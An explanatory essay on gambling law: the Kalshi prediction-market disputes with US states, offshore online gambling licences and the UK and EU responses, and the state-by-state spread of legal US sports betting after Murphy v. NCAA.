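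The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah files 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026) reports that an agent from Brown's office had placed 12 bets on Kalshi over two weeks, including one on a Utah Mammoth hockey game, for a total of $114. That was enough for the legal question, because Utah's objection does not depend on the amount staked. "Calling it a 'prediction market' doesn't change what it is," Brown said, according to Raymond's *Utah criminally charges Kalshi with promoting illegal gambling* (2026).

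DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics withdrew their prediction-market contracts from Utah within a week, according to *DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics Pull Back in Utah Over Kalshi* (Tupikova, 2026). Kalshi kept trading in the state, where it said more than 177,000 people used it, until 23 November. Prosecutors moved to drop the charges that day. They asked for a dismissal "without prejudice", which lets them file again, and Brown said they would if Kalshi came back. The details about Kalshi come from Inquisitr's *Utah seeks to dismiss 14 gambling charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, which also reports that Utah is still suing for the company's profits there and that seven companies in all have agreed to leave.

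Kalshi said it paused operations in Utah because the federal judge hearing the CFTC's case would not immediately block the state's enforcement. *Kalshi Pauses Utah Operations During Legal Fight* (Huntsman, 2026) attributes the pause to a refusal by an appeals court. Either way, Kalshi had lost the federal protection that it had in Arizona. The charges against the founders may also have led to the pause, which a year of letters and lawsuits had not achieved. The timing fits, and Arizona had charged only companies, but it is hard to separate the effect of the charges from the effect of losing federal protection.

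### The petitions to the Supreme Court

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to review its defeat. Disagreement between appeals courts is among the most common reasons the Court takes a case. The law professor Vladeck (2026) reported in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that the Court had three petitions from two of the appeals by early November, and thought the justices might step in as soon as the current term. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the petitions would not let the Court reach express preemption and so would leave the dispute only partly resolved.

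Thirty-nine states, with Ohio in the lead, and the District of Columbia have asked the justices to hear New Jersey's appeal (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). A similar group, including the attorneys general of Alabama, Idaho, California and New York, had already backed Nevada. So the dispute does not follow party lines, although the Trump administration has sided with the industry. States that profit from legal sports betting, which they have been free to allow since the Court's 2018 decision in *Murphy v. NCAA*, also have reason to object to a competitor that needs no state licence.

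Two associations of gambling regulators pointed out that state law does not apply to a Kalshi contract in New Jersey but does apply to the same contract elsewhere (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court*). If Ann buys her 60-cent contract on the home team in Newark, the state cannot act against the exchange, but if she buys it in Las Vegas, the exchange is taking an unlicensed bet.

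Native American tribes have mostly sided with the states. Many run casinos under a 1988 federal law, often with exclusive rights they negotiated with a state government. A betting app that works everywhere in the state makes those rights worth less. The Cabazon Band, whose 1987 Supreme Court victory over California led to the 1988 law, joined the call for review, and 23 tribes and gaming associations moved to support Utah.

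Sports leagues' positions are less clear. The National Football League also asked the Court to take the case, but it may only want a single answer, not a win for the states. The National Hockey League signed partnerships with Kalshi and Polymarket in October 2025.

On 7 December Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition. It accepts that the appeals courts disagree but says the lower courts should consider the CFTC's new rules first (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026; Tupikova, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*, 2026). This is a fair argument against the Nevada ruling, which rested partly on the old regulation, but a weaker one against the Ohio and Tennessee ruling, where the states won even on the assumption that the contracts were swaps. The new definition of a swap is still only a proposal, so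 the wait could be long.

### What an operator gains and risks while courts disagree

A state that can only recover profits gives a firm no financial reason to stop, however strong the state's case. Suppose a firm expects to earn $10 million in a state before the courts settle the matter, and thinks the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If losing only means handing back those profits, the firm gains $4 million on average by staying. The state would have to add a fine of more than about $6.7 million before leaving made more financial sense. If the firm wins, it also keeps its customers and the busy market that attracts more of them.

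States have stronger tools than that. New Jersey's law allows fines of up to $100,000, and prosecutors can bring many counts from a few bets, as Utah did. Some states let people who lost money on illegal gambling sue to recover it. Those recoveries could be many times the operator's profits, since an exchange keeps only its fee and the rest of the losses go to other traders. Prison is a different kind of penalty, because Mansour and Lopes Lara could not have treated it as a company operating expense.

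The risk also differs between firms. DraftKings and FanDuel hold betting licences in many states and need to stay on good terms with those states' regulators, which may be why they left Utah weeks before Kalshi did. Kalshi's main asset is its federal designation, which no state can revoke. But how well that designation protects Kalshi from the states depends on federal officials as well as judges. As recently as 2024, the CFTC was proposing to prohibit the contracts it now defends in court.

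Leaving a state also weakens an exchange's legal case. Kalshi told Utah officials that it would block access from the state, and it let customers there close their positions and withdraw their money. If it can run a national exchange without Utah, it will find it harder to argue that a federal exchange must be open to every state to work.

Delay helps whichever side won the most recent ruling. Kalshi can keep trading in New Jersey for as long as the injunction lasts, so its business there keeps growing while the state waits for the lower courts. In Utah, Kalshi has lost its customers and is waiting for an appeal.

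## Offshore licences for online gambling and the move to rules where the customer lives

Kalshi's offices and founders are in the United States, so a state that objects to its contracts can at least take it to court. Many online casinos and bookmakers of the 1990s kept out of their customers' courts by setting up in small countries that wanted their business and getting licences there. They then served customers in large countries that banned the same business or taxed it heavily.

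Suppose a bookmaker's customers live in a country that taxes online betting at 15 per cent. The bookmaker forms a company on an island where the tax is 1 per cent, buys a licence there and moves its servers to the island. Its terms say every bet takes place on the island, under the island's law. Customers deposit by card and notice no difference. The company can truthfully tell banks, software suppliers and advertisers that it holds a gambling licence. If the customers' government complains, the company replies that it has obeyed the law where it operates.

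Which country's rules apply depends on where the bet takes place. If someone in Ohio bets through a server in Antigua, either location is defensible, because a bet needs two parties. The company and its home regulator say the bet takes place at the server, while the customer's country says it takes place where the customer is.

### The first licences

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of under 100,000 people that otherwise relied mainly on tourism, began licensing online gambling in the mid-1990s under a law on free-trade zones. The industry brought it fees and office jobs. Antigua later told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the industry peaked in 1999, with 119 licensed operators employing about 3,000 people. By 2003 only 28 operators were left, with fewer than 500 staff, a decline Antigua blamed on American enforcement.

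Gibraltar, a British territory on the Spanish coast, attracted bookmakers seeking to escape British tax. In 1999 the bookmaker Victor Chandler moved its telephone betting there from London, so its customers no longer paid the 9 per cent that British bookmakers deducted to cover betting duty and other charges. Larger rivals opened offshore operations too. In 2001 the British government replaced its tax on stakes with a 15 per cent tax on bookmakers' profits. Some of the business returned to Britain, but Ladbrokes and William Hill moved their online betting to Gibraltar in 2009.

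Malta introduced its online licence in 2004, the year it joined the European Union. The licence offered low taxes and grounds for claiming access to the whole European market. The trade body IGA Group (2025) describes this as a "point-of-supply" model, in which a company that follows Maltese rules should be free to serve customers throughout Europe.

Curaçao, a Dutch Caribbean island, had the lightest system. Its government licensed four private companies, which sold sub-licences to gambling sites. This spared a small administration the work of checking applicants and gave operators a cheap licence quickly. Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Overhauls Gambling Regulation After Years of Criticism* (2025) says that thousands of betting sites operated this way with minimal oversight. Customers had to take complaints about a site to a company that earned fees from it.

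### Why host countries struggled to reach the operators

The customers' country could declare the business illegal, but extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and running a licensed casino was not a crime in Antigua. A fine or court judgment was worth little unless the operator had assets in the customers' country or a court in the licensing country would enforce it. The licensing country's regulator had no reason to help, because it collected the fees while any gambling problems occurred elsewhere. Governments could have prosecuted the players, but few wanted to.

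So prosecutors caught people who entered the United States. Jay Cohen, an American options trader, had moved to Antigua to run an online bookmaker called World Sports Exchange. He flew home in 1998 to fight charges under the Wire Act, a 1961 law that forbids betting businesses to take bets by wire across state or national borders. The defence argued that the bets took place in Antigua. A New York jury convicted him in 2000, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison. In 2006 federal agents arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of BetonSports, while he was changing planes in Dallas. These cases frightened executives but didn't stop the industry.

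### Antigua's case at the WTO

Antigua took the dispute to the WTO in March 2003. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)". Antigua said that this category covered gambling, and that the Wire Act and two other federal laws broke the US commitment. The United States replied that it had never meant to open its market to offshore gambling companies.

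A WTO panel sided with Antigua in November 2004. In April 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that the American list of commitments included gambling, and treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. But it accepted that the federal laws were necessary to protect public morals, a defence the agreement allows. The United States lost on the narrower point that another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races across state lines, so the ban did not clearly apply to domestic and foreign companies alike.

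The United States did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw gambling from its list and, in return, offered other members better access to services such as warehousing. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year and asked for the right to retaliate. The US trade representative's office (USTR) pointed out that this was more than three times the size of the Antiguan economy. The United States put the losses at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed retaliation worth $21 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of the claim.

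Much of the gap came from the narrow ruling. The arbitrators had to estimate what Antigua would have earned if the United States had complied. Because the violation concerned horse racing, they assumed that compliance would have opened only remote betting on horses to Antiguan companies, whereas Antigua had based its claim on the whole American online gambling market.

The award let Antigua suspend trade obligations worth up to $21 million a year, including its obligation to protect American copyrights and patents, but did not require the United States to pay anything. The arbitrators allowed the suspension because a small island that blocks American goods or services mostly hurts itself. According to InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S*, Antigua could in principle sell American CDs and software without honouring their copyrights.

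Antigua threatened to do so but held back. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reported that by September 2017 Antigua said the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million. The $200 million is roughly ten years of the annual limit, although the WTO does not order damages. Antigua won the legal argument but had no practical way to make the United States open its market.

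### Payments and poker

Offshore sites depended on American banks and card companies to take payments from American players. In October 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which made it a federal crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful internet gambling. The Act relied on other federal and state laws to define which gambling was unlawful. It also excluded trades on exchanges registered under the Commodity Exchange Act, and Kalshi benefits from that exclusion today.

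PartyGaming, a Gibraltar poker company listed in London, earned most of its revenue from Americans. It left the United States at once, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were private companies, stayed. They argued that the law did not cover poker because it was a game of skill, and they took over many of PartyGaming's American players.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement* (2012), most American banks and card issuers would not handle the poker companies' payments, so the companies paid intermediaries to disguise them. Deposits appeared on the banks' records as purchases of jewellery or golf balls from hundreds of nonexistent online shops. In a 2009 document, PokerStars acknowledged receiving money through company names chosen to hide any connection with it.

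On 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eleven people and sued PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. The case was much stronger because poker payments had been disguised from the banks. It was arguable whether poker counted as illegal gambling, but lying to a bank is fraud whatever the payment is for.

The case also revealed that Full Tilt owed players about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank two weeks before the indictment became public. It had told players their money was safe while paying its owners more than $400 million.

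PokerStars settled in July 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. It forfeited $547 million, part of which went to Full Tilt's American victims, and agreed to make about $184 million available to Full Tilt's players abroad. In return it got Full Tilt's assets and an end to the civil case. PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, who was still under indictment, had to leave management, and the company had to stay out of American real-money poker until the law allowed it. The law firm Duane Morris titled its article *PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker on path to online gaming licensing*.

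New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, but its regulator suspended PokerStars' application that December, mainly because of the charges against Scheinberg. In 2014 the Canadian company Amaya bought PokerStars' owner for $4.9 billion. New Jersey approved Amaya's application in 2015, and PokerStars opened there in March 2016. Scheinberg pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an illegal gambling business and paid a $30,000 fine.

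PartyGaming settled with prosecutors in 2009 for $105 million. After merging with Bwin and changing its name, it was taking bets in New Jersey by November 2013, more than two years before PokerStars. Obeying the payments law early therefore brought it an earlier licence, but PokerStars, which stayed in the US market after 2006, had the larger business. Full Tilt also stayed, and it collapsed. PokerStars' $731 million settlement was about 15 per cent of the price that Amaya paid. It is hard to say how much PokerStars gained by staying, because some of that price reflected customers in Europe and elsewhere.

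### How the UK closed the gap

The UK allowed offshore companies to serve its residents for years. The Gambling Act 2005 required an online operator to hold a British licence only if some of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain, so a company with servers in Gibraltar could take bets from Manchester without one. It could also advertise on British television, as could companies from the European Economic Area and a few approved places, including the Isle of Man and, from 2008, Antigua. The government relied on those places to supervise the operators.

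Ministers had hoped that operators would move to Britain for the respectability of a British licence. In 2007 the government set remote gaming duty, the tax on online casino games, at 15 per cent of profits, and few came. "Profits" means stakes minus winnings, which the industry calls revenue.

An online casino with £100 million of such revenue from UK customers would have owed £15 million a year in duty if it was based in Britain. Gibraltar charged 1 per cent, or £1 million, but capped the charge at £425,000 a year. Moving there would therefore have saved the casino about £14.6 million a year on the same games and players, and the UK would have collected nothing.

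In 2014 Parliament changed the licensing test from where the equipment was to where the customer was. From November that year, any operator serving customers in Great Britain needed a licence from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator. From December, operators owed duty on UK customers' gambling wherever they were based. The casino in Gibraltar now owed the same £15 million in duty as one in London, so moving no longer saved gambling duty, although Gibraltar's lower corporation tax was still a reason to stay there.

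| Period | UK duty on online casino games | Duty on £100m if based in Britain | Duty on £100m if based in Gibraltar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to November 2014 | 15% | £15m | None to the UK; £425,000 to Gibraltar |
| December 2014 to March 2019 | 15% | £15m | £15m to the UK |
| April 2019 to March 2026 | 21% | £21m | £21m to the UK |
| Since April 2026 | 40% | £40m | £40m to the UK |

Gibraltar's gambling companies challenged the tax in court, arguing that it restricted their freedom to provide services within the EU. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Gibraltar and the UK counted as a single member state for this purpose, so the companies could not rely on that freedom.

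Collecting tax from a foreign company is harder than declaring that it owes tax. HMRC, the UK tax authority, has agreements with Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and Guernsey to enforce gambling tax debts there. Operators based in some other places, including Curaçao, must appoint a UK representative, and HMRC's *General Betting Duty, Pool Betting Duty and Remote Gaming Duty* says HMRC may ask them for security worth six months of duty. For the casino in the example, that would now be £20 million. A licence also lets a company advertise and keep its bank accounts, and listed companies won't risk losing those.

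Rates have risen since tax stopped depending on where the operator is based. Remote gaming duty brought in £1.12 billion in 2024, according to Gaming Intelligence. At that year's rate of 21 per cent, this implies about £5.3 billion of taxable revenue, so the present rate would raise about £2.1 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. Under the UK government's *Gambling duty changes*, duty on online betting will rise from 15 to 25 per cent in April 2027, except on UK horse racing, where it will stay at 15 per cent.

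In 2001 the threat of companies moving abroad helped push betting tax down. In 2026 the government could almost double the casino tax rate because the tax now depended on where customers lived, so companies could not avoid it by moving. But customers can still use unlicensed sites, which pay no duty and can offer better terms, so a high rate may drive some of them away from licensed operators.

### Why EU gambling has no passport

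Malta offered operators a licence on the assumption that it would work across the EU, as a crypto exchange's licence now does. EU law gives companies the freedom to provide services, including gambling, in other member states. But member states may restrict this freedom when the public interest justifies it, and they have never agreed common rules on gambling.

Portugal had given a centuries-old charity, the Santa Casa da Misericórdia de Lisboa, the exclusive right to run lotteries and sports betting online. It fined Bwin, then based in Gibraltar, €74,500 for taking bets, and the Portuguese football league €75,000 for helping to offer and advertise them. Bwin argued that another authority already supervised it. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Portugal could regard that supervision as insufficient protection for its own residents, according to the court's summary, *Judgment of the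 Court of Justice in Case C-42/07* (2009). The judges doubted that even the authorities in an operator's home country could always assess its integrity.

Under the ruling, a host country's restrictions must still suit their stated purpose, go no further than necessary and avoid discrimination. Operators have used these conditions ever since to challenge state monopolies, for instance by arguing that a government cannot claim to discourage gambling while its own monopoly advertises heavily.

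Between 2019 and 2021, a player in Germany lost money on online slot machines and lottery bets offered by two Maltese companies, when German law prohibited both products. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026) confirmed in April that Germany could ban games that Malta had licensed, even though Germany later replaced the ban with a licensing system. EU law also allowed Germany to treat the player's contract as void and order the companies to return the lost stakes.

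Refunds can cost an operator far more than it earned. Suppose one player loses €10,000 and another wins €9,000, leaving the operator with €1,000. If the operator refunds the loser and the winner keeps the prize, the operator loses €9,000 overall.

### Malta's 2023 law

Players in Austria had been winning refunds for years, often in lawsuits financed by outside companies. To collect from a Maltese company, a player usually has to enforce the Austrian judgment in Malta, where the company's assets are. EU rules normally require each member state's courts to enforce the others' civil judgments.

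In June 2023 Malta added Article 56A to its Gaming Act, an amendment better known as Bill 55. It requires Maltese courts to refuse, as a matter of public policy, foreign judgments that treat a licensed operator's services as illegal when Maltese law allows them. It also blocks lawsuits in Malta that make the same claim against operators. The Malta Gaming Authority, the country's regulator, says the article adds no grounds for refusal beyond those already in EU rules.

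Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, disagreed in April 2026. The court's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026), reports his view that the article is "manifestly incompatible" with EU rules on enforcing judgments. He said a court cannot refuse to enforce a foreign judgment merely because it thinks the foreign judge misapplied EU law. He added that a Maltese licence is valid only in Malta and in states that choose to recognise it, and that protecting an important industry from large claims does not justify the article.

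The judges did not answer that question. The case came from Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company that finances players' lawsuits. It had paid a lawyer for an opinion on Article 56A, and the lawyer had concluded that Maltese courts would not apply it. A Maltese court then did, and the company sued the lawyer. On 19 November 2026 the Court of Justice held the Austrian judge's questions inadmissible, because the dispute was about whether the lawyer's opinion had been reasonable at the time, not whether it was right (*Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026)). One Austrian lawyer told Goldsmith of rumours that the parties had invented the case to get the question before the Court of Justice (*Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (2026)).

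Article 56A remains in force, but its legality is unsettled. In June 2025 the European Commission sent Malta a letter of formal notice, the first step towards taking a member state to court. *Malta's Gaming Sector*, published on Mondaq, reports that the procedure was still open in 2026. Even if the article were struck down, Maltese courts might refuse foreign claims on other grounds. CSB Group, a Maltese corporate services firm, describes a January 2026 judgment in which a Maltese court refused an Austrian claim by relying directly on EU law instead of Article 56A. The court objected that players wanted their losses back while keeping their winnings.

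Malta's law against enforcing foreign judgments may make it easier for creditors to freeze money that an operator keeps outside Malta. In May 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Mr Green, a Maltese-licensed operator. Mondaq's *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments is a relevant factor* explains that courts can take the law into account when deciding whether a claim is urgent enough to freeze a company's bank accounts in other EU countries.

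Malta has also objected to Austria's proposed new gambling law. Its formal opinion barred Austria from adopting the law before 7 December 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*), and Austria must explain how it will respond.

### Curaçao's reform

Curaçao, by contrast, has tightened its licensing. A new law ended sub-licences on 24 December 2024, and operators now need a licence directly from a public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority. The change was partly due to pressure from the Netherlands. According to Coincub's *Curacao Gaming License 2026*, a guide on a crypto website, the Dutch government made the reform a condition of pandemic aid.

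The change has been slow. In December 2025 the regulator let some operators continue on provisional licences because it had not finished reviewing them. A month later, after complaints from the industry, the Curaçao Gaming Authority's *Postponement of Local Substance Requirement under LOK (Article 5.12)* (2026) gave all operators until April 2027 to establish a real presence on the island.

The regulator expected higher fees and closer supervision to drive some companies away, and said this was deliberate. The Curaçao Chronicle (2026) reported that by July 2026 some operators serving Latin America were looking at other jurisdictions. The reform left companies that wanted only a cheap licence to show their banks with no reason to be in Curaçao. Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, already sells online gambling licences to such companies.

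## How legal sports betting spread across US states

Each US state decides whether to allow sports betting and licenses the companies itself, so a bookmaker cannot use a New Jersey licence to take bets from people in Texas. Betting apps check where a customer's phone is before they accept a bet. The system works like a point-of-consumption rule, so companies had to win over the states one at a time. Only Nevada had full legal sports betting before May 2018, but by the end of 2025, 39 states had some form of it.

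### Daily fantasy sports

DraftKings and FanDuel, now the two largest online bookmakers, began by offering daily fantasy sports, which they said was not betting. A customer pays an entry fee and picks a line-up of real athletes, within a budget too small for a line-up of only stars. The athletes earn points for their performance in that day's or week's games, and the best line-ups win prizes.

DraftKings and FanDuel relied on an exception in the 2006 federal law against online gambling payments, according to The Next Web's *DraftKings and FanDuel sent cease-and-desist letters by the State of New York* (2015). The exception covers fantasy contests that reward knowledge and skill, if the organiser fixes the prizes in advance and the result depends on statistics from more than one game. But the law left state gambling laws in place, and Congress wrote the exception before either company existed,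 when fantasy sports mostly meant season-long leagues among friends.

On 10 November 2015 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, ordered FanDuel and DraftKings to stop accepting "wagers" from New Yorkers (Breslow, 2015, *Attorney General Orders FanDuel, DraftKings, Out of New York*). Lewis Rice's *Perhaps Just a Fantasy After All* (2015) lists six states that already classed the daily contests as illegal gambling, and says Schneiderman seemed content with season-long leagues. Three days after the order, players rallied outside Schneiderman's office, and both companies sued him shortly afterwards (Roberts, 2015, *FanDuel, DraftKings file lawsuits against NY Attorney General*). The companies also urged players to write to officials.

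A judge ordered the companies to stop that December. An appeals court let them continue for a while, but in March 2016 they agreed to leave New York while the case was pending. In June the legislature passed a law that declared fantasy contests to be games of skill and required operators to register and pay tax. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it in August, and the companies came back.

Opponents sued, because New York's constitution bans most gambling. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the law by four votes to three in *White v. Cuomo* (2022). The majority held that the ban does not cover contests of skill in which entrants have substantial influence over the outcome and compete for fixed prizes.

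This fits Barry and Pollman's view that customers influence legislators more than they influence judges. But the legislature had other reasons to act, including new tax revenue and the companies' paid lobbyists, so it is hard to say how much the players achieved. All six states on Lewis Rice's list now have some legal sports betting.

### Murphy v. NCAA

A 1992 federal law, the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, still forbade states to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" ordinary sports betting. Congress exempted Delaware, Montana, Nevada and Oregon because they already had some sports betting (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)*, 2019). It also gave New Jersey a year to set up betting in its casinos, but the state took 20 years to act, according to SCOTUSblog.

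New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs college sport, and the four major professional leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state instead repealed its own sports betting bans for casinos and racetracks, arguing that a state does not "authorize" something merely by ceasing to prohibit it. The lower courts rejected this argument.

On 14 May 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion relies on the rule against commandeering, which lets Congress pass laws that bind people and companies but not order state legislatures to pass laws or keep them. Forbidding New Jersey to repeal its ban on sports betting amounted to ordering the state to keep it.

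Seven justices accepted that reasoning, and six of them struck down the whole Act. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have kept the parts that did not give orders to state legislatures, such as the restriction on private bookmakers. The ruling created no right to bet, and Congress could still ban sports betting directly. Alito wrote that federal law displaces state law only when it regulates private parties. Kalshi's argument against the states meets that condition because it relies on a statute that regulates exchanges.

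### The count from 2018 to 2026

Mississippi, Pennsylvania and West Virginia had passed betting laws before the ruling, in case New Jersey won. Fox Sports lists when betting became legal in each state. The table counts a state from the year its first full sportsbook opened, whether online, in a commercial casino or on tribal land. It leaves out Washington, DC, which joined in 2020.

| End of year | States | New that year |
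|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | (Nevada, long established) |
| 2018 | 8 | Delaware, New Jersey, Mississippi, West Virginia, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island |
| 2019 | 14 | Arkansas, New York, Iowa, Oregon, Indiana, New Hampshire |
| 2020 | 19 | Illinois, Michigan, Montana, Colorado, Tennessee |
| 2021 | 31 | Virginia, North Carolina, Wyoming, Arizona, Washington, South Dakota, Connecticut, Louisiana, Florida, Maryland, Wisconsin, North Dakota |
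| 2022 | 32 | Kansas |
| 2023 | 37 | Ohio, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Kentucky, Maine |
| 2024 | 38 | Vermont |
| 2025 | 39 | Missouri |
| 2026 (to November) | 39 | None |

The total matches the 39 states in USAFacts' *How much revenue does sports betting generate?*, but the states differ widely. A lawsuit shut down Florida's betting app within weeks of its opening and kept it closed for two years. Nebraska allows betting only in person. New Mexico's tribes opened sportsbooks under their existing gambling agreements with the state, so the legislature never voted on sports betting.

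### The states that held out

Legal Sports Report's *Sports Betting States* lists 11 states without legal sports betting: Alabama, Alaska, California, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Minnesota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas and Utah.

Tribal rights explain several of them. In California, tribes have the exclusive right to run Las Vegas-style casinos. In 2022 a group of tribes proposed a ballot measure to allow in-person sports betting at tribal casinos and racetracks, while DraftKings, FanDuel and other companies backed a rival measure for online betting. The two campaigns spent more than $400 million, much of it on attacking each other. About two-thirds of voters rejected the tribes' measure, and more than four-fifths rejected the companies'.

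Sports betting bills in Oklahoma have passed one chamber or various committees, but the tribes and the executive branch cannot agree on who would get licences, according to the National Council on Problem Gambling's *States That Considered Sports Betting in 2025*. Minnesota's tribes and racetracks have had a similar dispute. Such disputes can be settled, as in Arizona, where a 2021 law allows up to ten licences for tribes and ten for the professional sports business. The governor signed it that April and online betting opened in September, according to Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026).

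In other states, the obstacle is the constitution. Utah's prohibits all gambling. Georgia needs a referendum to amend its constitution, and the House overwhelmingly rejected a resolution to hold one in 2026, according to the trade site HelloRookie's *Sports Betting Industry Drops $10 Million Into Georgia’s 2026 Elections*. Texas also needs an amendment, and its anti-gambling lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, stood in the way until voters removed him in November 2026. James (2026), in *Texas Gambling Expansion Possible, But Not Guaranteed*, thinks his removal improves the prospects for legalization but doesn't guarantee it.

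### Four channels of diffusion

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when a government becomes more likely to adopt a policy because others have. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In learning, officials adopt a policy after seeing it work elsewhere. In competition, they act to avoid losing business or tax revenue to a neighbour, or hold back because they would lose it by acting alone. In imitation, they copy a government they want to resemble, whatever the policy's results. In coercion, a more powerful government pushes them, as Congress did when it threatened to withhold highway money from states with low drinking ages.

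Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with children. A child who leaves a hot stove alone after seeing someone get burned has learned, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

All four mechanisms can produce the same pattern, in which one government acts and its neighbours follow. To tell them apart, Shipan and Volden studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. For example, they measured learning by how widely other cities in the state had adopted a law, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had. They found evidence of all four, although the effect of imitation faded soonest. Larger cities were better at learning and less influenced by the risk of losing business to their neighbours.

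### Competition for bettors and tax

In a hypothetical pair of neighbouring states, each state's residents would lose $500 million a year to bookmakers if betting were legal at home. If only one state legalises, the other's residents cross the border and lose $100 million a year there. A state that legalises collects 15 per cent of the money lost within its borders as tax. Each $100 million lost also costs the bettors' home state $16 million in unpaid debts and addiction treatment. The table shows one state's yearly gain or loss.

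| | Neighbour bans betting | Neighbour legalises |
|---|---|---|
| This state bans betting | 0 | −$16m |
| This state legalises | $75m + $15m − $80m = +$10m | $75m − $80m = −$5m |

Each state does better by legalising, whatever the other does, so both legalise and each loses $5 million a year. If both had kept their bans, neither would have lost anything. This happens only when the costs are close to the tax. If each $100 million lost cost the state $20 million, a ban would be better whatever the other state did. If it cost less than $15 million, both states would gain from legalising, even without pressure from each other.

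Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, measured how much betting crosses state lines, using spending data from more than 80 million bank and card accounts in 1,690 counties from 2018 to 2025. They tracked deposits with online bookmakers before and after a county's own state or a nearby state legalised betting, and compared them with deposits in counties far from any legal state. Legalisation multiplied spending within a state about tenfold. Where betting was still illegal but a legal state lay within 15 miles, spending rose by 132 per cent, about 14 per cent of the increase in states that legalised. This effect declined steadily with distance and disappeared at around 60 miles. The accounts show where people live, not where they bet, but the decline is good evidence that people were travelling to bet.

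Missouri was especially exposed because Kansas City borders Kansas and St Louis borders Illinois. Goss and Mangrum estimate that Missouri residents were depositing $348 million a year before the state legalised, and that legalisation would bring in $188 million a year at a 10 per cent tax rate. They also estimate that Illinois would lose $83 million a year if Missouri and Wisconsin both legalised online betting.

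These tax estimates are probably too high. Goss and Mangrum apply the tax rate to deposits, some of which customers later withdraw, whereas Missouri taxes what bookmakers keep after paying winners and deducting promotions. InGame reported that customers staked $543 million in December 2025, the first full month of legal betting, and the state collected $521,200. Without the deductions for promotions, bookmakers that kept a tenth of the stakes would have owed about $5.4 million that month, or $65 million over a year at the same pace.

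Goss and Mangrum studied what bettors did, not why legislators or voters made their choices. Missouri's voters approved betting in November 2024 by 2,961 votes out of nearly three million. Nebraska's residents live even closer to legal online betting, about 19 miles away on average, and the campaign there told voters that the state was losing tax to its neighbours. DraftKings and FanDuel each gave the campaign $10.4 million. Voters still rejected online betting in November 2026 by about 55 per cent to 45 (Hong, 2026, *Nebraska voters block measures to legalize online sports betting*). Competition from neighbouring states may have tipped the close vote in Missouri, but it was not enough in Nebraska.

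Research on older forms of gambling also supports competition as an explanation. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) found that a state without a lottery was more likely to adopt one in a given year if more of its neighbours had one. Shipan and Volden describe a later study of states' gambling agreements with tribes, which found that both learning and competition helped explain a state's first agreement, but only competition explained later ones.

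Competition between states has not driven betting taxes down to a common low rate, though Britain's experience in 2001 might suggest it would. Goss and Mangrum put the rate at roughly 7 per cent in Iowa and more than 50 per cent in New York and Oregon. New York can keep a high rate because the tax depends on where the customer is, as it has in Britain since 2014.

### Learning, imitation and coercion

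States probably learned from one another to some extent. By 2021 legislators could see that the apps worked and how much tax they raised, and 12 states opened sportsbooks that year. But the pandemic had also damaged state budgets, so many states had the same reason to act at the same time, even without an example to follow.

Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is also a poor fit here. They could treat wide adoption as a sign of success because research had shown that antismoking laws worked. Sports betting brings in tax revenue within months, but its social harms take longer to appear. Goss and Mangrum find that overdue debts start to rise only after about a year. A legislature that looked at a neighbour's first year would have seen mostly the benefits.

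There is less sign that states imitated one another, at least by following the leading states. California and Texas, the two most populous states, still have no legal sports betting, and the first states to offer it after the ruling included Delaware, Mississippi and West Virginia.

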